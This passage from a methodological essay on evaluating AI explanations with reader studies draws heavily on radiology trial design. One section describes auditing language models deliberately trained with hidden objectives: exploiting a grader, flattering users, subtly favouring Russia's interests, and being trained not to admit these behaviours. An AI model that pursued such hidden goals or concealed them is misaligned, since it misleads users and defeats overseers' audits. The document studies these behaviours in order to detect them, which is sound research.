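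Saliency maps often highlighted the tag in faulty models, but also in sound models that ignored it. With one simple method on the dog photographs, the sound model's maps were more similar to the correct explanation of the faulty model (0.76) than the faulty model's own maps were (0.71). A person who took a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would often judge a sound model faulty. An explanation study therefore needs to include sound models, and some of their images should contain the suspicious signal. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

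Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one of two groups about the possible false signals. The uninformed group gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. With one kind, which ranked the most influential training examples, the sound model also got a median of 3. In the informed group, only people using TCAV rejected the faulty model, giving it a median of 2. TCAV measures how much the model's output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes, so it suits people who already suspect a particular false signal.

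*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a score for comparing explanations of any kind and argues that some may reveal a false signal that nobody has identified. A good score would show that an explanation contains the information, but not that a person would notice it.

### Explanations with a known amount of error

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know the fault is there, but they don't know how accurately the explanation method describes it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, published in March 2026, removed this uncertainty by using a simulated AI and artificial heatmaps. Each case was a wavy line with a peak or a valley added at a random place. The AI called the line Class A if the addition was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The rest of the line had natural peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed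 the heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap marked only the place, so it didn't reveal the class.

The researchers made the heatmaps less correct by shifting the highlighted region sideways, so that it covered as little as 55% of the true region. The maps otherwise looked alike. The 200 participants, all with university degrees, each predicted the AI's answer for 20 lines, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

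| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy | People who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than at 100%. The effect of going from 100% to 85% was uncertain, and could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 2. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, probably because people were already close to guessing. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% right, but many others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody scored above 75%.

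Even a perfect explanation did not guarantee understanding. When asked what the AI was doing, some people described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the line underneath. Of the 23 who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could name the rule. The others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, or may have struggled to put what they knew into words.

People's own sense of understanding was a poor guide to accuracy. Among people shown heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those shown perfect heatmaps. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, and mostly little or none otherwise.

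The experiment is strong evidence that faithfulness can matter, but it doesn't show how faithful a real explanation needs to be. It tested only one kind of error, a highlight shifted sideways, and researchers usually measure faithfulness differently. People also trained and took the test with the same quality of heatmap, so poor maps may have stopped them from learning the rule, from applying it, or both. Because nobody worked without a heatmap, we can't tell whether the worst maps misled people or just didn't help them.

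The simulated AI was also always right, so any explanation that accurately described the AI was also accurate about the task. The researchers propose varying these two kinds of accuracy separately, so that some cases have a faithful explanation of a bad rule.

### Testing claims about the inside of a model

For a model that already exists, researchers can test an explanation by intervening. Suppose the proposed explanation is that an internal feature represents snow and that the model uses it to recognise wolves. Researchers can switch the feature off and see whether the model stops labelling huskies in the snow as wolves. They can also turn it up in pictures without snow and see whether the model labels more huskies as wolves. Because damaging any part of a model may change its output, they can switch off other features of similar strength for comparison. If the predicted changes don't appear,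 the explanation is probably wrong.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), such causal methods produce claims that are easier to disprove than those based on heatmaps, but many current explanations of model internals still fall short. An intervention also tests only the claim in question. It could confirm that the snow feature matters without showing whether the model also relies on something else.

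A hidden objective makes a harder test because the fault concerns what a model tends to do across many conversations. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and others, four teams of researchers investigated a language model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. The teams did not know the objective in advance, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. As a reader study, this experiment had four readers and one case. It shows that people can find such a fault, but it provides little evidence of how often they would find others. The same people also cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

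*AuditBench* provides many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by combining 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, with two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. They checked that each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. An AI agent then investigated the models in place of human readers and made ten guesses about each model's behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time.

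The answer key for these models is incomplete. The researchers know which behaviour they planted, but the original model may have had other faults that they didn't remove. If an investigator reports one of those, the scoring will count a correct finding as a mistake. In a study with human readers, someone should check unexpected findings, ideally without knowing which explanation the reader saw.

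### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model to show the faulty behaviour. Natural faults mostly arise during ordinary training, while the model is learning many other things. If the brief extra training leaves unusually clear traces, a study that uses planted faults may overestimate how well explanations work for natural ones.

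*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., July 2026) provides good evidence for this concern. The researchers planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still greatly affected how easily AI investigators and automated measures could detect a quirk from the model's internal signals. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed the quirk's training examples into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise.

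If planted faults are generally easier to find than natural ones, failing to find a planted fault is more informative than finding it. People who can't find a planted fault with the help of an explanation will probably struggle with natural ones, but those who find it might still miss a natural one.

But careless planting can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace found that some published models with planted faults had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. One type, trained to answer only yes or no about whether to buy a car, gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one common tool for reading internal signals worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

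The two results are compatible because training can make a fault unrealistically easy to find if it is too narrow, or unrealistically hard to find if it damages the model. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model reliably shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise writes and processes text much like the original. To repair some of the damage, they average the faulty model's weights with those of the original. They also planted more realistic faults, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They checked for this tendency by comparing the model's answers to medical questions that differed only in whether the patient was described as a woman.

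These checks make planted faults more credible, but they can't show that results will carry over to natural ones. The most direct test is to use the same method on both. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) sets this as a goal for programs that detect planted triggers, known as trojans. It also warns that a model nobody has tampered with may have natural weaknesses that look like trojans, so researchers need to check their supposedly sound models too.

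Realism still matters when researchers only want to know which of two explanations is better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that examine a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to investigate. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by almost 4 points. A study that planted its faults in only one way could therefore recommend the wrong explanation.

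A sensible answer key would include faults planted in several ways, with results reported separately for each, and some natural faults that researchers have confirmed. Adebayo and colleagues cite one candidate, a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Such cases are scarce, and readers may have heard of the famous ones, but even a few would show whether success with planted faults extends to natural ones.

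## The sampling of cases

A reader study shows how people perform only on the kinds of cases it contains. Radiologists therefore decide which patients they want to learn about, then draw cases from that population using a rule.

The simplest rule is to take consecutive cases, which prevents researchers from leaving out awkward ones. To test software for mammograms, they might include every woman aged 50 to 70 without breast implants who came for routine screening from January onwards, and stop when they had enough cases. The FDA accepts this approach, provided that the developers did not use the same cases to build the software.

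Consecutive sampling is impractical when a disease is rare. Gallas, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, took their cases from a trial of digital and film mammograms that had enrolled 49,528 women. Only 0.8% of the women with dense breasts had cancer. At that rate, a fully crossed reader study would need 5,000 cases to include 40 cancers. Researchers usually use enrichment instead, including a higher proportion of positive or difficult cases than occurs in ordinary use.

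Enrichment with difficult cases is called stress testing. The cases must still be ones the software is meant to handle. For example, the FDA would allow extra patients with small polyps in a test of software for polyps of all sizes. The agency encourages stress tests because they need fewer cases, but warns that they can exaggerate the benefit of software that helps most with difficult cases. The stroke study by Jeong and colleagues may have exaggerated the benefit in this way, since most of its strokes were small or very early.

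The FDA advises against choosing cases by how well the software did on them. Suppose the software finds 60 of 100 faint tumours. If the researchers keep only those 60, a doctor who follows every mark will have a sensitivity of 100%. Researchers inflate a saliency method's results in the same way when they test it only on images for which its maps looked sensible.

A sample can also leave out an important group, which causes spectrum bias. A study of healthy volunteers and patients with large tumours has no patients with harmless lumps, who are the hardest to tell from patients with cancer. An explanation study has the same problem if it includes obvious errors and obviously correct answers but no correct answers that look wrong.

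### How prevalence changes reading

Prevalence is the share of cases that are positive. A radiologist who knows that half the patients in a study have cancer may be quicker to call for more tests than in an ordinary clinic. The FDA calls this context bias.

To measure it, Gallas and colleagues ran five reader studies, each with 20 radiologists, and told them how common cancer was in each set. In three of the studies, most of the cancer-free mammograms had looked normal to the radiologists in the original trial. In the other two, nearly all had led those radiologists to ask for more tests. These are the average results for digital mammograms, with the trial's own results for comparison:

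| Cancer-free cases | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
| Mostly normal-looking | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| Mostly normal-looking | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| Mostly normal-looking | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |
| Mostly suspicious | 26.1% | 71% | 41% | 0.65 |
| Mostly suspicious | 45.2% | 75% | 36% | 0.63 |

As prevalence rose, the radiologists called back more women, both with and without cancer, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.02. Replacing normal-looking cancer-free cases with suspicious-looking ones lowered the AUC by about 0.07. The choice of cancer-free cases therefore affected the AUC more than prevalence did.

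In the trial, digital mammograms had beaten film by 0.11 in AUC for women with dense breasts, but film came out slightly ahead in all five reader studies. Prevalence can't explain the whole gap. Radiologists in the trial could also look at earlier mammograms, and the reader studies had to use different image processing. Gallas and colleagues attribute the conflict between the trial and their five reader studies to the image processing and to differences in the statistical analysis.

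Earlier evidence on the AUC is mixed. Gallas and colleagues cite experiments by Gur and others in which prevalence shifted radiologists' confidence ratings but did not significantly change the AUC. They also cite Egglin and Feinstein, who found that the AUC differed between prevalences of 20% and 60% when radiologists looked for blood clots in the lungs.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared an enriched set with real practice. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the daily work of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. False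 alarms rose from 20% to 27%, though the difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists in this experiment did better overall in the laboratory, but Gur and colleagues found the opposite in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others new to them. They had performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another. Both experiments changed the setting and the prevalence together, so neither isolates the effect of prevalence.

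Experiments that change only people's expectations are more useful for this purpose. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists searched one set of 47 chest X-rays for signs of cancer, with clinical histories that made cancer seem more or less likely. They reported too much disease when they expected more of it.

One sentence of instructions can change how people search. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, had students search displays that always contained one or two targets. Some students read instructions that implied this, while others read that there would be "up to" two. Those who thought a display might be empty gave up sooner, missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. The difference lasted the whole session because the students received no feedback.

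In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, both experts and novices changed their cut-off to suit the prevalence only if they received feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested the effect of feedback on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but people missed fewer of them when half of the separate images used for feedback were cancerous than when 20% were. The mix of practice cases in an explanation study could therefore affect how readers judge the real ones.

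Adding readers does not remove the bias. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that 10% of cells were cancerous and missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting improves accuracy only if each person is right more than half the time.

Researchers also can't detect the bias just by checking how hard readers worked. In *No stone unturned*, Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues (2026) had people rotate virtual cubes to look for a letter T. People missed more targets when 10% of the displays had one than when 50% did, but both groups spent as long on the empty displays and uncovered as much. This task resembles opening documents to check an AI's answer more closely than ordinary visual search does.

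Students may not react as specialists do. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more willing. A study that uses students in place of doctors could therefore get even the direction of the bias wrong.

The AUC is a fairly safe way to compare conditions in an enriched set, but sensitivity and specificity measured on such a set are poor predictors of their values in ordinary use.

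### The same reader at 50% and 1%

Even if readers behaved the same way at every prevalence, their answers would be more trustworthy at some prevalences than at others. Prevalence affects both the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive calls that are right, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of negative calls that are right. Suppose a reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% reads 1,000 cases.

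| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 500 | 10 |
| Correct positive calls | 400 | 8 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 7% |
| Negative predictive value | 82% | 99.8% |

At 1% prevalence, more than nine in ten of the reader's alarms are false. The FDA notes that predictive values from an enriched study are therefore biased, and that correcting them requires a prevalence estimate from outside the study.

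The correction can be large for people checking an AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. Planted errors accounted for 312 of the 1,272 expert ratings, so about 59% of the disagreements were justified. If only 2% of the system's outputs were wrong and the experts behaved the same way, 1,000 ratings would include about 9 justified disagreements and 98 unjustified ones, so only 8% of the disagreements would be justified.

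### The share of wrong outputs

Explanation researchers often choose cases so that half of the model's outputs are wrong, as Hase and Bansal did. Others use a lower but still high share. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 12 of 40 mammograms came with wrong suggestions. A high share makes sense, because a study with two wrong outputs would reveal little about whether people can catch them. But the share also affects which explanation seems best.

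In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught more wrong recommendations with similar meals than with ingredient lists (63% against 48%) but accepted slightly fewer right ones (78% against 81%). Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The advantage of similar meals in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is then

15 × *w* − 3 × (1 − *w*).

| Wrong recommendations | Accuracy with similar meals | Accuracy with ingredient lists |
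|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| 25% (as in the experiment) | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| 5% | 77.3% | 79.4% |

Similar meals are the better explanation if more than about 17% of the recommendations are wrong, and ingredient lists are better otherwise. The 3-point difference on right recommendations may be due to chance, but any explanation that makes people more suspicious of both right and wrong outputs will have a break-even point like this. The same formula also applies when comparing an explanation with none.

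Overall accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. If following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the 15 in the formula becomes 75 and the break-even point falls to about 4%. Similar meals would then be the better choice even when only 5% of recommendations are wrong. A researcher who reports only overall accuracy has implicitly chosen both the error rate and the relative harm.

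This arithmetic assumes that people catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with 208 people who searched for a T among similar letters. A simulated AI drew a box around what it took to be the T. When the AI was right half the time, people almost always noticed if it had boxed a wrong letter in a display with no T, but they noticed significantly less often when it was right 95% of the time. Each person in the 95% group saw only two errors of this kind, and a larger follow-up experiment found a similar downward trend that was not statistically significant. The evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the other research on rare targets. A study with many wrong outputs therefore probably overstates how often people will catch errors in daily use.

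Hand-picked examples are a worse problem, because no later calculation can correct for them. If a researcher chooses ten striking explanations, nobody knows how many of the model's other explanations are like them. Such examples belong in the training session, where they can show readers what a method does.

### When the case is a feature inside a model

To evaluate labels that describe internal features, researchers have to sample twice, first choosing which features to test and then which inputs to show for each one.

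The choice of inputs can create a false impression of understanding. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018, by finding the sentences in a collection that activated each neuron most. In one collection, a neuron seemed to respond to song titles. But in 58,645 sentences from a set of questions about Wikipedia, its top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Many other neurons also showed a clear pattern in each collection. Someone who looked at only one collection could have written a convincing label that failed on another.

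A better test is to have people predict activity on new inputs. In large experiments published in 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activated part of a vision model, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Larger and more accurate models were no easier to understand.

Much of the work since then concerns sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In an early study, also from 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored such features and ordinary neurons without knowing which was which, and the features scored much higher.

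Recent studies choose their features in very different ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) interprets the 100 features that score highest for responding to a single concept. This selects test cases by the method's own score, the kind of selection the FDA advises against for software. The result can show that some features are interpretable, but not how many.

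*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) drew 100 features at random, which allows an estimate for the whole set. Four people and two AI models rated images generated to illustrate each feature, without knowing which method had produced them. But the images were generated, not sampled from the inputs the model receives in use, so a clear image may still be a poor guide to when the feature is active.

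*From Input to Output* (2026), one of the newest studies with human raters, used a stratified sample, in which the researchers divided the features into groups and drew some from each. The 40 features covered different layers of the model and low, middle and high scores from an automated system. Two researchers rated the plausibility of each interpretation without seeing the system's score or each other's ratings, and they agreed on whether the interpretation passed for 92.5% of the features. Including low-scoring features makes this a fair test of the scoring system. However, the share of the 40 that passed does not estimate the share for the whole model, because the researchers chose how many features to take from each group.

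A study that samples features carefully can still show judges a narrow sample of inputs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) balances its features by how often they are active, but shows its judges, which are AI models, only the 15 passages that activate each feature most. For a feature active on 10,000 passages, that is 0.15% of them. If a feature labelled "snow" responded strongly to snow and weakly to white shirts, judges that saw only the top 15 passages might miss the shirts.

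A reader should therefore see examples from the feature's full range of activity. The test should use different inputs, including some that barely activate the feature and some that fit the label but don't activate it at all. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of six vision models, some participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image. The researchers had first removed features that were active too often, leaving between 545 and 1,305 per model. This filter may be reasonable, but like any exclusion criterion in radiology, it limits the results to the features that remain.

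Researchers also have to decide what counts as the natural mix. Suppose a model has 9,000 rare features, each active on one word in 100,000, and 1,000 common ones, each active on one word in 100. Labels are right for half of the rare features and 90% of the common ones. Counting each feature once, 54% of labels are right. Weighting each feature by how often it is active raises the figure to about 90%, because nearly all activity comes from common features. The weighted figure suits a display that people consult during ordinary use, while the unweighted one is better for a search for hidden faults, which may involve rare features.

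### Using the same cases again

Good cases are expensive, so researchers want to reuse them. But with reuse, developers can gradually adjust a method to suit a particular test set, even without meaning to. If the software has not changed and the researchers only want to try another way of displaying its marks, the FDA allows them to use the same cases with new readers who don't know the earlier results. If the developers have trained the software further, the agency encourages new cases.

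A company that still wants to reuse cases should draw them at random from a larger collection that keeps growing, and limit how often it uses each one. Developers should see only summary results. The FDA also recommends logging everyone who opens the data and reporting results separately for new and reused cases. If a method does much better on the reused cases, its developers have probably tuned it to them.

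Explanation researchers face the same problem when they share public test sets. Researchers testing a new way of displaying an explanation can reuse old cases with new readers, but those testing a new explanation method need new cases. Publishing the planted faults in a set of models makes the study easier to check, but it also lets developers design for those faults and future readers learn the answers. One compromise is to publish some cases and keep the rest private for later tests.

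### Sampling by group and reweighting

An enriched study can still give an estimate for ordinary use if the researchers know how common each kind of case is. Suppose they want to test explanations for a model that answers customers' questions. They take a random sample of 2,000 answers from one month and check them all. They find 1,700 that are correct and look correct, 200 that are correct but look doubtful, 40 that are plainly wrong and 60 that are subtly wrong. They draw 40 at random from each group, so each reader judges 160 answers under each condition.

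The table shows invented results. A right decision means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| Group | Natural share | Right decisions without explanation | Right decisions with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, looks correct | 85% | 96% | 95% |
| Correct, looks doubtful | 10% | 80% | 74% |
| Plainly wrong | 2% | 85% | 87% |
| Subtly wrong | 3% | 30% | 60% |
| All, as sampled | | 72.8% | 79.0% |
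| All, in the natural mix | | 92.2% | 91.7% |

The last row is the sum of each group's result multiplied by its natural share. The explanation raises accuracy by about 6 points in the study's own mix but lowers it slightly in the natural one. It could still be useful in the natural mix, because per 1,000 answers, readers would catch about 35 of the 50 wrong ones instead of 26, though they would also raise about 15 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does, so studies should report the results for each group alongside the totals.

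Equal groups are convenient but not ideal for the reweighted result. Here, 40 answers carry 85% of the weight, so one unusual answer among them can move the total by 2 points. Researchers who mainly care about the natural mix should draw more cases from the largest group. The confidence interval should account for uncertainty in the natural shares as well as variation between cases.

Reweighting corrects for the mix of cases but not for how readers behave when they expect many errors. The instructions should therefore describe the mix in the same words under every condition, and the practice cases should not suggest a different mix. Where possible, researchers should also insert a few test cases into participants' ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, and compare how often participants catch the errors there and in the study. This takes months and needs the participants' consent in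 advance, but it directly tests whether the study's results apply when errors are rare.

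## Differences between readers

Two studies that use the same cases can reach different results because readers interpret the cases differently. In *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994), ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. Twenty-seven of the women were found to have breast cancer within three years. The radiologists called each mammogram normal, probably benign, indeterminate or suspicious for cancer, and all ten chose the same category for only nine women. For a quarter of the women, at least one radiologist recommended a biopsy while another recommended only routine follow-up.

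### Skill and caution

These are the results for five of the ten radiologists, counting only "suspicious for cancer" as a positive call:

| Radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 93% |
| B | 74% | 94% |
| D | 74% | 85% |
| I | 44% | 99% |
| J | 37% | 97% |

Readers B and D found the same share of the cancers, but D raised false alarms for 15% of the women without cancer and B for only 6%. D was therefore less skilled at telling the two groups apart. Reader I found far fewer cancers than B but raised hardly any false alarms. If ratings follow bell curves, as many ROC models assume, Readers B and I lie on almost the same ROC curve. They may have been equally skilled, with Reader I wanting stronger evidence before calling a mammogram suspicious. With only 27 cancers, this comparison is rough at best.

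In a larger US survey, 108 radiologists from 50 mammography centres read the same 79 mammograms. Their sensitivities spanned at least 40 percentage points, but their AUCs varied by only about 11%, which also suggests that caution varies a lot. A difference in false positives alone therefore can't show who reads better. AHRQ's *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* reports that recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false positives as older ones, but they may also have found more cancers.

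The distinction matters when each reader sees only one explanation. If the more suspicious readers happen to get explanation A, readers will catch more errors with A than with B, even if A is no better. Comparing AUCs reduces this problem, and having every reader use both explanations largely removes it.

Howard's team also discussed six of the mammograms with eight of the radiologists to find out why they disagreed. Some had missed a finding. Others had noticed the same specks of calcium but disagreed about whether the specks looked harmless. Others agreed on what they saw but not on whether it was worrying enough to act on. A highlight on the image might help a reader who has missed something, but it would probably do little for one who has seen it and isn't worried.

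### The same reader twice

The ten radiologists read the mammograms again five months later. With 50 of the mammograms, the radiologists were given only the woman's age both times, and the typical radiologist repeated their own biopsy recommendation on 91% of these. In the first round, two different radiologists typically agreed on 85% of all 150 mammograms. Since radiologists disagreed with themselves about 9% of the time and with colleagues about 15% of the time, much of the disagreement between colleagues may come from individual radiologists being inconsistent.

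Readers sometimes change their verdicts when they judge the same case again, and this noise is easy to mistake for the effect of an aid. It made Olayinka's comparison of readings with and without an AI's suggestions hard to interpret. Researchers can measure the noise by having readers judge some cases twice under the same condition. Suppose a reader changes 6 of 40 verdicts when rereading without an explanation, and 8 of 40 when rereading with one. The explanation probably changed few verdicts, but it could still be useful if the changes are mostly corrections, so researchers should count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately. They should also repeat some cases with the explanation both times, because an explanation may make a reader more consistent without making them more accurate.

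### Who gains from help

An aid can make some readers more accurate and others less accurate. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients, with and without an AI's predictions. Most read 30 cases with the AI and 30 others without it, while 33 read the same 60 cases both ways. The radiologists gave each of 15 possible findings a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far this was from the reference standard.

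Across all findings, the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from an 8.9-point increase to a 5.6-point decrease. Some of this spread is chance, since each radiologist read few cases. Yu and colleagues allowed for that by moving each radiologist's estimate towards the group average. After this adjustment, the half who gained more still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36. The average over everyone was close to zero, so reporting only that average would have suggested that the AI had little effect.

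Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which readers would benefit. Errors in the AI's predictions affected the results much more clearly.

Radiologists who did worse without the AI did not reliably gain more from it, though measuring their unaided skill and their gain on the same cases would have suggested that they did. Suppose a radiologist's usual error is 10 points, but bad luck raises it to 13 on the unaided cases. Even if the AI doesn't help, the error will probably fall back to about 10 on the aided cases, and the AI will seem to have removed 3 points. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided skill on one set of cases and the gain on another. When they used all the cases for both, each extra point of unaided error seemed to add 0.36 points of benefit. With separate cases, the link was no longer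 statistically significant.

Some recent experiments with language models suggest that less experienced readers gain most. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports on a May 2026 brain-scan study by Severin Schramm and others, in which expert neuroradiologists gained only marginally. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, help from a language model significantly improved trainees' first-choice diagnoses of brain tumours. This may be partly because trainees have more room to improve.

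The readers in Schramm's study also affected the quality of the help they got. According to *The Expertise Paradox*, an earlier account of the same work, the models based their suggestions partly on each reader's description of the scan. The models' lists of three diagnoses were most often right when a neuroradiologist had written the description, so the experts got better suggestions even though they needed less help.

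In 2021, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance* reviewed studies of chest imaging and found that less experienced readers benefited more in some studies, while more experienced readers benefited more in others. An explanation study should therefore report the effect for each reader as well as the average, and should not assume that novices will benefit most.

### Agreement is not accuracy

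Many explanation studies report how well their raters agree, often using Cohen's kappa. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The radiologists in Howard's experiment had a median kappa of 0.47 for their diagnoses, on a version of the measure that gives partial credit for near misses. By a common rule of thumb, this is "moderate" agreement.

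The formula does not account for whether the readers' judgments are correct. Suppose four people check 100 answers from an AI model, of which 30 are wrong. The explanations are fluent for all 30 wrong answers and 40 of the correct ones, and clumsy for the other 30 correct ones. Ann and Ben reject every answer with a clumsy explanation and accept the rest. Cara and Dev check the facts. Each correctly judges 80% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

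| | Ann and Ben | Cara and Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 100% | 68% |
| Chance agreement | 58% | 53% |
| Kappa | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Wrong answers each person catches | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Accuracy of each person | 40% | 80% |

Cara and Dev look unreliable but are right twice as often as Ann and Ben, who agree perfectly and miss every error. Real raters may resemble Ann and Ben if they all respond to the same misleading cue, such as confident writing. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers agreed on most of their ratings of feature labels, which shows that they applied similar standards, but not that the labels were right.

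Disagreement between readers limits their average accuracy. If two readers give opposite verdicts on 32 of 100 answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 84%. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is also useful for finding unclear instructions during a pilot, but it should not be the main result when a reference standard is available.

### Who reads explanations, and what expertise changes

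The readers in explanation studies range from anonymous online workers to specialists. Colin and colleagues recruited people online, while Hase and Bansal used undergraduates. Adebayo and colleagues included people who had trained models, who are more like the engineers who would use explanations to find faults. Some researchers now also use AI systems as raters. In medicine, several groups have recruited doctors, and their experiments show how expertise can affect the result.

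In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with written advice that was always correct. Some were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Sometimes the X-ray also had marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.7% among the non-radiologists and by 3.4% among the radiologists, but only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant.

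The paper's title relies on that difference in significance, which is weak support because the two gains are similar and the main statistical model did not test whether the effect of the marks depended on expertise. The study also had only six usable cases. Because the advice was always right, a physician who copied it every time would have scored 100%. The experiment shows that marks can help people accept good advice, but it did not test whether they help people reject bad advice.

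In a later experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong on two of them. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the suggestion, which is a local explanation because it concerns a single output. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray. The researchers called this a global explanation because it describes how the AI reaches its decisions in general.

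| | Correct diagnoses with local explanations | Correct diagnoses with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the difference could easily be due to chance, and most physicians made mistakes with either explanation. Physicians also followed the AI more readily and quickly when they saw boxes, whether or not the AI was right.

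Expertise affected when the boxes helped. When the AI's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the AI reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. Studying only one group would have given misleading guidance for the other. But this pattern comes from eight cases, and 166 of the 220 physicians were residents, so "expert" here mostly means working in the right specialty. Radiologists made the explanations by hand, so the experiment compared two formats and did not test whether a real model's explanations were faithful.

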